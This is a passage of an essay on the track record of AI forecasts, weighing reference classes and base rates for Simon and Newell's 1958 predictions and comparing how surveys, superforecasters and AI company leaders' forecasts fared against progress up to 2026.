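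Mitchell next criticizes the language used to describe AI, building on a complaint McDermott made in 1976. McDermott said researchers would name a piece of a program UNDERSTAND and then believe that it understood, and he suggested that they call it G0034 and see whether they could still convince anyone. Mitchell sees the same problem in benchmarks. Programs could often use statistical shortcuts in the test material to find the right answers on tests with "reading comprehension" or "language understanding" in their names. When programs beat people on these tests, headlines announced that computers now read better than humans.

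People still commit this fallacy in 2026. ARC-AGI-3 has AGI in its name, but a model can do almost perfectly on it without being AGI under any of the definitions that forecasters use. However, the complaint doesn't apply to the results in mathematics. A proof that a computer has checked line by line is still a proof, whatever we call the process that produced it. Likewise, a working program still runs, and a corrected customer record is still correct. The more AI's achievements consist of finished work rather than test scores, the less a misleading name can inflate them.

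The last assumption is that intelligence is all in the brain, so a machine could have it without a body. Newell and Simon founded their research on this assumption, proposing that a system for manipulating symbols has everything it needs for general intelligence. Mitchell cites work in psychology and neuroscience which suggests that even abstract concepts rest on physical experience, and that emotions and social life are part of what makes people intelligent. As an example of the mistake, she quotes Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that understanding documents at a human level would probably take trillions of connections. The largest networks then had billions, but Hinton predicted that "the hardware people will fix that".

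Results since then mostly support Hinton. Much larger networks without bodies now summarise contracts and find proofs that mathematicians had missed, so a great deal of abstract thought does not require a body. A defender of Mitchell can answer that the models benefited from bodily experience indirectly, by learning from the writing of people who had bodies. That may be true, but a forecaster cares whether a machine can do the work, and learning from other people's experience seems to be enough for much of it. The objection still applies to skills that people rarely write down, such as how a nurse sees that a patient is about to fall.

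### Trends that Simon and Newell lacked

In 1957 nobody had a series of measurements to extrapolate. Simon had a few programs, most of them new, and a sense that research was moving fast. Forecasters now have records of how much computing power developers use to train models and how benchmark scores rise. They also have estimates of how long a task an AI system can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. These trends are a better basis for forecasting than enthusiasm, regardless of how accurate the forecasts based on them have been so far.

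The measure of task length shows why extrapolating a trend is both attractive and dangerous. Suppose that AI systems can reliably do software tasks that take a person one working day, and that this length doubles every six months. A working year has about 250 working days, so the systems would reach year-long projects after about eight doublings, or four years. Simon could not have done a calculation like this for chess in 1957, because no program had a rating yet.

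In 1988 Berliner could extrapolate a trend in chess ratings to forecast a chess result, and he came within a year of the right answer. But the calculation above uses a trend in software tasks with a clear test of success to forecast all intellectual work. Suppose that AI systems can handle only tasks one thirty-second as long when the work is messier, as in managing a difficult client. If that length also doubles every six months, the gap is five doublings, which adds only two and a half years. If progress on messy work is much slower, the software trend can't be used to date it. A forecaster who infers general ability from such a trend may be repeating the first-step fallacy with better data.

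Some obstacles to AGI may also be missing from every forecaster's list. Simon and Newell, however, knew about two of their main obstacles and underestimated them. Shannon had published calculations of the search tree's size seven years before the banquet. Moravec recalls that in AI's early days many people suspected that their computers were much too small, but hoped that clever mathematics and better machines would soon make up the difference.

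Common sense is a better example of an obstacle that people discovered when their programs failed. In the 1980s, companies built *expert systems*, programs that applied rules written by human specialists. These programs failed in unfamiliar situations because the rules left out everyday knowledge that the specialists used without realizing it. A review of the plans would not have found the gap, since the people writing the rules were unaware of it.

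Forecasters in 2026 can ask how developers plan to deal with known obstacles, such as errors over long tasks and work whose quality is hard to check. They can only allow extra time for obstacles that nobody has identified, and they can't work out how much from present trends. They have to estimate it from how often, and by how much, similar past forecasts were wrong.

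## What is the right base rate for a pioneer's forecast?

The base rate depends on which past forecasts count as similar, and people can reasonably disagree about that. If we group the chess forecast with the other three in Simon's talk, none of the four came true in time. If we group it with Berliner's 1988 forecast, which also gave computers ten years to become world champion and came true a year early, the success rate is one out of two.

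Every forecast belongs to many classes with different base rates, and nothing in the forecast determines which one to use. This is the *reference class problem*. A narrow class contains cases that closely resemble the new one, but so few that luck has a large effect on the rate. A broad class contains many cases, but most of them differ from the new one in ways that may matter.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh point out in *AI prediction case study 1* that people who argue from past cases seldom defend their choice of cases. Their own case is the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, whose organisers thought that ten people could make a significant advance towards machine intelligence in one summer. A reader replied that the proposal was more like a project estimate than a forecast, because it gave a goal, a staff and a schedule. The reader would compare it with other ambitious projects,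 such as Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and the Manhattan Project. Even this more careful grouping has mixed results, since the first project failed and the second built the atomic bomb.

Four reference classes could reasonably supply a base rate for the 1958 predictions: forecasts of general machine intelligence by AI's founders, all recorded forecasts of general machine intelligence, forecasts by pioneers in other fields, and long-range forecasts that someone has systematically scored.

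### What AI's founders said about general intelligence

Muehlhauser went back to the original sources for the best-known early forecasts. The dated ones come from only three people: Simon, the mathematician I. J. Good, and Marvin Minsky, who helped organise the Dartmouth workshop. The last column of the table gives the lateness ratio as of December 2026, assuming nobody has yet built what they described.

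| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Years allowed | Lateness ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | about 20 | 3.3 |
| Simon | 1960 | Machines capable of any work a man can do | 20 | 3.3 |
| Good | 1962 | A machine that sets off explosive progress in science, in 1978 | 16 | 4.0 |
| Good | 1965 | A machine far beyond any person's intellect, probably by 2000 | 35 | 1.7 |
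| Minsky | 1967 | The problem of AI "substantially solved" within a generation | about 30 | 2.0 |
| Good | 1970 | The same machine as in 1965, in about 1994 | 24 | 2.3 |

Good was less certain than the table suggests. In 1959 he gave his twenty-year forecast a margin of a factor of one and a half either way, or about 13 to 30 years, and in 1970 he allowed ten years either side of 1994. Between 1962 and 1970 he also pushed back by 16 years his date for a machine that could transform science. A generous judge might say that present systems already meet his 1959 description, and perhaps Minsky's from 1967, in which case the ratios for those forecasts have stopped growing.

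These forecasts are the most relevant by subject, since they are about general ability and come from Simon's own field and period. But we learn almost nothing from their success rate, which had to be zero because AGI has not arrived. The size of the errors is more useful. If AGI came in 2031, the six ratios would lie between about 1.9 and 4.3, so the chess ratio of 4 would be near the top.

After his sentence of 1960, Simon went on to say that people would keep the jobs in which they had the greatest comparative advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving, and services that depend on meeting face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting anything like human-level AI. But Simon could have meant the sentence literally, because comparative advantage would leave people with work even if machines could do every job better, just as a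 surgeon who types faster than her secretary still leaves him the typing. Simon was not predicting a machine that does every job more cheaply than a person, which is the test that Grace and colleagues set in their survey.

The most extreme early forecast probably does not belong in the class. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. The reporter was also unreliable on other facts, misspelling the name of the robot the article was about and calling Alan Turing "Ronald". If we counted the quotation, its lateness ratio would be at least 7, the highest in the class.

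Other founders were more cautious, and most of them left no date to score. Shannon, who also helped to organise the Dartmouth workshop, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. By 1977 John McCarthy was saying that it would take five to 500 years, a forecast that can't be shown to be too early until 2477. Most early publications in the field contained no forecast of when general intelligence would arrive. A reference class of founders who published dates leaves out what may well have been the majority.

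### Every recorded forecast of human-level AI

A larger class contains everyone who has put a date on human-level AI. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a timeline. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, taking the midpoint when someone gave a range.

Of the 62 expert forecasts, 21 put AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert forecasts. This is the best-known evidence for the "fifteen to twenty-five years" habit that Sarma and colleagues describe. The habit is modest, since about two thirds of the experts gave some other figure, and Armstrong and Sotala call the expert result weak evidence on its own. They were more troubled by how similar the expert and non-expert forecasts were. They also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before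 their own deaths, and found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Research on expertise gives a reason to expect poor forecasts here. People become good at judgements when they make many similar ones and soon learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but someone who predicts human-level AI may never find out, and will not get to practise on a second case. Armstrong and Sotala add that work is much easier to predict when it needs only effort and money than when it needs a new idea. Their example of the latter was proving the Riemann hypothesis. They thought the problem's age hinted that a proof was not imminent, and argued that any forecast of such a result would need much wider error bars. Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis 14 years later.

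Armstrong and Sotala also compared the 15 forecasts that had already failed with the full set. They found that the two looked alike, and suspected that recent forecasts shared the faults of the old ones. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 one person predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and another in thirty. By the end of 2010, with no AI, six of the nine forecasts have failed: three ten-year forecasts, two twenty-year ones and one thirty-year one. The failed forecasts are shorter on average than the full set because short forecasts come due first, even though the way people forecast never changed. So if the failures in a real collection look just like the whole collection, the way people forecast probably did change.

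In the collection AI Impacts analyzed, all six forecasts from before 1980 put AI less than 30 years away, while the median for the whole collection was 30 years. If early and late forecasts came from the same distribution, the chance of this would be one in 64. Forecasts from before and after 2000 are much alike. So there is some evidence that the founders' generation was unusually optimistic, but little evidence that later forecasters improved much between the 1980s and the 2010s.

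The collection is also less varied than its size suggests. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports that 65 forecasts remained after the group removed duplicates, survey results entered as one person's view, and other unsuitable entries. By Muehlhauser's count, only five of these came from AI scientists before 1971, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Those three groups supply 46 of the 65 forecasts, or about 70%. The people who gathered the forecasts worked for an institute with ties to the futurists' circle, and Muehlhauser thinks searchers with other contacts might have found quite different ones.

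The 1972 poll that Donald Michie reported is better evidence of what ordinary researchers thought. By Muehlhauser's figures, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. No such machine existed when the fifty years ended in 2022, so the largest group was right.

The choices were coarse, and somebody who really thought 35 years may have ticked 50. Even so, Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that the median answer was further off than in almost every survey since, and that the poll had several times as many respondents as there are other recorded forecasts from before 1980. If the poll and the famous quotations disagree, the quotations are the outliers. (By 1972 the respondents had watched the deadlines of 1967 pass, so the poll cannot tell us what researchers expected in 1957.)

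Some later forecasts were much longer than "twenty years". Fifty years after the Dartmouth workshop, participants at a conference at the college were asked for the earliest date at which machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports that 41% of the 123 respondents chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". If AGI arrives before 2056, those answers will prove too pessimistic, but a list of failed predictions compiled today cannot include them.

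People tend to predict earlier dates when they volunteer a forecast than when they are asked for one. AI Impacts found a gap of very roughly ten years between public statements and surveys of similar people. It also found that researchers who work on AGI gave dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers did. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* suggests that people who already think AGI is feasible are more likely to choose to work on it, and then make a large share of the forecasts. They may also know more, and the data cannot separate the two explanations. But a pioneer's public forecast is subject to selection both for who enters the field and for who volunteers a prediction, and it would be surprising if neither made it too early.

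### Pioneers who said "never"

Pioneers of other technologies have often been too pessimistic. DeepMind's paper cites Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power alongside Simon's optimism, and Rutherford knew more about the atomic nucleus than almost anyone alive at the time. Armstrong and Sotala quote a Boeing engineer who said that nobody would ever build a bigger plane than the 247, which held ten people.

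The lateness ratio used for Simon's forecast doesn't work for forecasts of "never". They predict an infinite time, so the ratio is zero however long the technology takes. Averaging Simon's 4 with Rutherford's 0 would give 2, which describes neither man's mistake. A reference class that includes pessimists therefore needs a simpler score, such as whether the forecaster was right about what would exist on a stated date.

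Two anecdotes also cannot show whether pioneers say "soon" too often or "never" too often. That requires a collection of forecasts that were not chosen for being embarrassing. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions Americans made in those fifty years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular subject was unrelated to it.

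Wise also found that, in the period studied, predictions of no change were about as accurate as predictions of change. This weakens any argument from the 1958 predictions that sceptics' forecasts are more reliable.

Wise's collection covers experts and amateurs in many fields, though, and few of them had founded a technology. A closer match would be a collection of every dated forecast that the founders of aviation, radio, nuclear power and so on made about their own inventions. Nobody seems to have assembled one. Until somebody does, the record of pioneers in other fields is a reason to take errors in both directions seriously, but is not enough to calculate a base rate.

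### Forecasts that somebody has scored

Several studies have checked large numbers of old forecasts to measure how often they were right. The most useful for this purpose is *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), which Carie Mullins carried out at Muehlhauser's request. She took forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead from 16 reports on technology, population, energy, the economy and the environment, and her team could establish the outcome of 435. A forecast counted as a success if the event missed its predicted date by no more than 30% of the forecast's length, so an event forecast for ten years ahead had to happen seven to thirteen years after the forecast.

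| Forecasts | Number checked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years ahead | 47 | 34% |
| 11 to 20 years ahead | 128 | 33% |
| More than 20 years ahead | 260 | 36% |
| Extrapolating measured trends | 80 | 48% |
| Judging trends without measurements | 37 | 41% |
| Computer or mathematical models | 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios and games | 133 | 30% |
| Asking experts | 61 | 16% |

The first three rows sort all the forecasts by horizon, and the others sort most of them by method. Looking further ahead made no clear difference to accuracy once the horizon was ten years or more, but the method made a large difference. Forecasters who extended a measured trend did three times as well as experts who relied on opinion, as Simon and Newell did.

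The evidence for that 16% is thin, however. All but one of the 61 expert forecasts come from a single 1964 RAND Corporation report. If its panels shared a mistaken view of the future, that mistake would have affected many of the forecasts. Mullins estimates that random guessing would have scored 21% and concludes that every method did better than that. The test behind this conclusion does not support it, because failing to show that the experts were worse than guessing does not show that they were better.

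Mullins reports that long-range forecasts are as likely to be too late as too early, but they are probably too optimistic more often than this suggests. The size and direction of an error can only be measured once the predicted event has happened, which was true of 236 of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis. A prediction of a technology that still does not exist was plainly too early, but it is left out of the comparison. Some of the other 187 forecasts were not about dates, so nobody can say how much more often forecasts are too early. The analysis also dropped twelve forecasts as outliers because they were off by more than 23 years, and it would have dropped Simon and Newell's chess forecast, which was off by 29.5 years.

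*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used a similar method on forecasts that included shorter horizons, and found that those with shorter horizons were more accurate. It also concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. Simon and Newell's record on chess and theorems fits that conclusion well, but the RAND experts' record does not, since only about a third of the events they predicted had happened when Mullins checked.

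Other studies give much higher scores. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked a panel to judge 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had said in 1967 were very likely in the last third of the twentieth century. The panel, which according to Open Philanthropy (2017) consisted of eight experts from industry and universities, judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers and communication. If Simon and Newell had allowed 33 years, as Kahn and Wiener did, instead of ten, they would still have missed the chess title by six and a half years. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, rated forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and found an average accuracy of 0.76.

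Success rates of 16%, 34% and about 80% cannot all be the base rate for long-range forecasts. They differ partly because some subjects are easier to predict and partly because of how the forecasts were scored. Mullins checked 32 forecasts from the same book by Kahn and Wiener and judged 12 of them correct.

Muehlhauser came to think that we can learn very little from records of past long-range forecasts, and Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* sets out his reasons. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. A 1964 RAND report included a forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and whether that came true depends on whether a chess computer counts as one. Other forecasts are precise, but nobody kept the statistics needed to check them. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, and being right half the time is a good result for someone who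 claimed 50% confidence but a terrible one at 90%. It is also hard to know how difficult the forecasts were, and anyone can build a good record with easy predictions, such as that the population will grow.

His remaining reasons concern what we can infer from the scores. The forecasters usually had little incentive to be accurate, since nobody planned to check their forecasts. The studies were not experiments, so one method may have scored better than another because people used it on different subjects. A modern forecaster who has read about base rates and practised estimating probabilities may also do better than a committee in 1964.

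Muehlhauser found further problems in the study he had commissioned. A 1975 forecast correctly described the large antennas that spacecraft communication stations would have in 1985, but Mullins marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had them in 1972. Another forecast said 55.2% of Canadian women would be in work in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which most people would call close, but the forecast counted as a failure because the share had passed 55% in 1985. Scoring errors like these make the success rates too low for a comparison with Simon and Newell, who said "within ten years" and would have been right if a computer had won the chess title after two.

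The psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of political and economic forecasts avoids most of these faults, because he wrote the questions in advance and asked for probabilities. The experts' probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of about 15 percentage points for questions one or two years ahead, and about 16 points for longer horizons, usually three to five years. The forecasts explained about 16% of the variation in outcomes at the shorter range and 13% at the longer. So accuracy started low and fell only a little over the period that a short timeline covers. However, Tetlock's questions were about elections, budgets and wars, and most had an obvious base rate.

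This is how the candidates compare:

| Class | Size | Success rate | Relevance | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI founders on general intelligence | 6 forecasts by 3 people | 0, unavoidably | Same field and period | Cautious founders gave no dates |
| All recorded forecasts of human-level AI | 65, mostly from 3 groups | 0, unavoidably | Same subject as AGI timelines | Enthusiasts volunteer more forecasts |
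| American technology forecasts, 1890–1940 | Large, but few pioneers | Under half | Many fields, both hopes and doubts | Loose on dates |
| Scored forecasts 10 years ahead | 47 | 34% | Same horizon, few about AI | Strict and sometimes odd scoring |

A base rate between 15% and 50% is defensible for an expert's ten-year forecast that isn't based on a measured trend. The 34% rate for scored ten-year forecasts is a reasonable starting point, because those forecasts cover the same length of time and could have come true.

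### Four predictions or one?

The remaining difficulty is how much to learn from the 1958 predictions themselves. Laplace's rule, a simple formula for estimating a success rate from a few cases, shows what is at stake. Suppose that before seeing any cases we think every success rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* independent cases, the expected rate is

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

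The formula in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. It gives 1/2 when there are no cases, and 1/6, or about 17%, after four failures and no successes.

But the four failures were not independent. The same two people made all four predictions on the same evening, from the same few programs and with the same confidence in heuristics. The chess prediction failed because computers were far too slow and the problem far too large, so it should not surprise us much that the theorem was late too. If the four count as one case, the formula gives 1/3, twice the previous answer. This estimate is also much less certain, since four independent failures would let us be 95% sure that the true success rate was below 45%, while one failure only lets us be 95% sure that it was below 78%.

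The four predictions should count as somewhere between one and four independent cases. A standard correction divides the number of cases, n, by 1 + (n − 1)r, where r is the correlation between them, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always succeed or fail together. With r at 0.5, the four predictions count as 4 / 2.5 = 1.6 cases, and Laplace's rule gives a base rate of about 28%. The correlation is below 1 because the psychology prediction depended on what psychologists chose to do. The other three had so much in common that 0.5 is probably too low for them.

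Laplace's rule also starts from a belief that few people hold, that a bold ten-year forecast is as likely to succeed as to fail. We can start from the scored forecasts instead. Suppose we count their 34% as ten cases, 3.4 successes and 6.6 failures, because the class is large but only loosely similar. One more failure lowers the expected rate to 31% (3.4 out of 11), and four independent failures lower it to 24% (3.4 out of 14). Starting with the broad class and adjusting for the narrow one according to its size is a sensible way to handle the reference class problem in general. On this method, Simon and Newell's famous failure lowers the estimate by between three and ten percentage points, probably nearer to three.

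### Why we remember the failures

The success rate is lower still among the forecasts that people remember. Suppose that 30 of 100 bold forecasts come true, and that later writers quote one failure in five but only one success in 25, because a correct forecast soon looks obvious and makes a dull anecdote. They will quote 14 failures and about one success. A reader who knows only the quoted forecasts will think that more than 90% of bold forecasts fail, when the true figure is 70%.

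Something like this has happened with chess. Berliner's forecast of the same event was right, but hardly anyone cites it as a lesson about AI timelines.

Repetition and hindsight also make the failures look worse. Writers leave out the paragraph in which Simon explained what people would still be doing in twenty years, and repeat the *Life* quotation without Minsky's denial. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh read the whole Dartmouth proposal and found it careful and well organised, with little sign of the arrogance people remember it for. The proposers knew that exhaustive search was hopeless and that creativity would be hard to program, but they had no good way of knowing that understanding English would prove much harder than calculations only clever people could do.

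Correcting for how people remember past forecasts should not excuse Simon and Newell, whose predictions missed their deadlines by a wide margin. Some of their contemporaries judged better. Muehlhauser guesses that someone who had spent a working week on the question in the 1960s would have come closer to Shannon's caution than to Simon's optimism.

### What a good reference class would contain

A reference class that could settle the question would contain only forecasts with a date and a test that two strangers would apply in the same way. Such a class is hard to build. AI Impacts notes that Armstrong's method could assign dates fifty years apart to "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years", though the people who said them probably meant much the same thing.

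Anyone collecting forecasts to estimate this base rate would have to choose them without knowing how they turned out, for instance by taking every dated prediction in thirty years of a journal or a conference's proceedings. That sample would include unremarkable successes and forgotten pessimistic forecasts. The collector could also count people and occasions instead of sentences, so that one speech or panel could not dominate the result. Estimating a success rate of about 30% to within ten points either way would take about 80 independent forecasts, and the 1957 talk supplies between one and two.

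The forecasts should also resemble the new one in time span and basis. A five-year forecast that extends a measured trend has little in common with a ten-year forecast based on a feeling of momentum, even if both are about AI and made by people building it. Few forecasts of the first kind exist from before about 2015, because the field had few trends worth extending. The closest matches for a short timeline in 2026 are therefore recent forecasts about AI, many of which have now come due.

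## Have recent AI forecasts been too early or too late?

Most people who answered forecasting surveys between 2022 and 2025 expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, especially at mathematics. The heads of AI companies, who have more in common with Simon and Newell, tended to predict milestones too early. Their errors have been smaller than that of the chess prediction, which was off by a factor of 4, but most of the forecasts checkable so far covered only a year or two.

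### Surveys that expected slower progress

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a study of threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. It had 172 questions, and 38 of them now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

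| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, superforecasters gave these outcomes a probability of less than 10%, and the experts gave them about 25%. Those forecasts were poor, but all four outcomes were surprising mainly because language models improved faster than people expected. The four errors are therefore closer to one mistake than to four, as are Simon and Newell's four failed predictions.

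The same forecasters overestimated progress in carbon removal, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected machines to remove hundreds of thousands of tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, but the actual figure was about 10,000. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high.

Forecasters made a larger error about famous open problems. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences predicted when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, and Todd gives their median prediction as about 2054. AI took less than two years. In October 2026, Todd counted a solution that OpenAI had published in September, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The lateness ratio is about 0.07, compared with 3.9 or 6.9 for the theorem that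 Simon and Newell predicted.

If the chance of success is the same every year, a median of 2054 implies about a 4% chance within two years, so the result was very surprising but not impossible. It is also somewhat unclear how much of the work AI must do to meet the condition. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) points out that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

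Expectations had risen by the following summer but were still too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which later gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, surveyed 277 experts in August and September 2025 for its *Wave 2* (2025). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. If the chance is the same every year, 60% by 2040 implies only about 7% by November 2026.

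Todd was on the panel and gave a 7% chance for the period up to December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who expected such a result soon. He made the prediction in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, called it "pure fantasy".

LEAP's forecasts for the end of 2026 have also mostly proved too low. On FrontierMath, Todd predicted 32% by then, more than most of the panel expected. The best models had reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. The panel's median expert had expected 75% in 2030.

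Experts also underestimated progress in programming. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The result is less dramatic than it sounds because, according to a comment on the post, the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

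In April and May 2026, the panel also forecast the length of software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR tested a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed and measured 3 hours and 6 minutes. Nearly all the improvement the panel expected by the end of the year had therefore already happened.

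### Forecasts that came close

Some forecasters did much better. In a survey about 2025, 421 volunteers predicted scores on five tests, and Epoch AI compared their median predictions with the actual scores. The starting scores below are the ones the volunteers first saw, though OpenAI's o3 model had raised some of them by the time the survey closed.

| Test | Start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
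| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the survey's medians were almost exactly right, two were too low and only one was too high, even though the volunteers were mostly junior people in AI with short timelines, who might be expected to overestimate everything.

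The forecasts for 2026 in Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI's future, look well judged so far. In January the blog gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance of managing each of five harder ones. If those probabilities are right, AI should manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones.

Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) concludes that AI milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected on average. By 13 August, AI had finished a Pokémon game, solved the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad and probably made a simple visual novel. Its new theorems arguably met the harder standard of work fit for a top journal. Mathematics was far ahead of expectations, while practical organisation was only about on schedule. Nobody had documented an AI planning a child's birthday party from start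 to finish, and planning a wedding for 100 guests was still well beyond AI's abilities.

Older forecasts do not all err in one direction either. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, from writing school essays to folding laundry. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed their answers after ChatGPT appeared and judged them "just right" overall. Yet a 2023 post on Planned Obsolescence concluded that most experts were surprised by how fast language models improved in 2022 and 2023. Both can be true, because forecasts covering many skills can be right on average and still be badly wrong about the skill that improves fastest.

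### Forecasts by people who expected AI soon

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming and develops into superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked its numerical predictions for 2025 and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. With more data, they raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026. A month later, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put it at 70% to 90%.

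Progress at 65% of the predicted pace gives a lateness ratio of about 1.5, and the August range gives 1.1 to 1.4. By mid-2025 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.5%, while the scenario had predicted 85%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June, though its revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast. The forecasters graded their own work. Their February figure of 65% came from averaging within categories first, and a plain average of all the predictions would have given 75%.

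*AI 2027* describes the course of events its authors thought most likely, but their median dates were later. A project's most likely finishing date is usually earlier than its median one, since a delay can last for years but nobody can finish before today. Its authors should therefore have expected roughly what has happened, with events running somewhat behind the scenario. The scenario's most important predictions are about 2027 and are still open.

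Predictions by famous people have done worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five by early September, and only one had come true, that AI would win olympiad gold by 2025. The other four were:

- Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark that radiologists would soon be unnecessary
- Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
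- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

Five forecasts are too few to give a reliable success rate, and the site picks the "loudest" ones. Marking them right or wrong also hides the size of the error, because a forecast that comes true three months late gets the same mark as one that comes true fifty years late. Hinton allowed five years, and radiologists are still in short supply after ten, so if we judge his remark by what has happened to jobs, the ratio of actual to predicted time is already above 2. Musk's failed prediction is the most relevant of the four to AGI, because it was about general ability and came from the head of an AI company.

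### Todd's ranking

Todd compared several groups' forecasts of AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were the main group that overestimated it, "and only a little". As a rule of thumb, he suggests that what the leaders said would happen in six months tended to happen in six to 18.

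Todd has a stake in the answer. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that AGI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing the companies' hype. He includes his own forecasts in the comparison and reports that, of five formal ones, three fell within his stated range and two were much too slow, an error that supports his case.

The short period of the comparison matters more. According to Todd, AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. His forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one, and they were too low because the new trend continued. If progress had slowed to its earlier rate, they would have been too high, and people might now be praising the superforecasters' caution. A comparison that began in 2016 would have included Hinton's prediction about radiologists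 and the driverless cars that companies promised for 2020, making the enthusiasts look worse.

The phrase "only a little" also understates how far off company leaders' forecasts can be. An event predicted to take six months that takes between six and 18 has a lateness ratio between 1 and 3. At the top of that range, today's leaders are proportionally nearly as far off as Simon and Newell were about chess. Their error seems smaller because a one-year delay is easier to tolerate than a thirty-year delay.

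### Test scores, money and jobs

Forecasts about AI's effects on the world have a more mixed record than forecasts of test scores. Forecasters have most clearly underestimated revenue. The volunteers predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together be earning $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an out-of-date starting figure. But many of the volunteers expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the corrected figure would have given only about $19 billion. Superforecasters then expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

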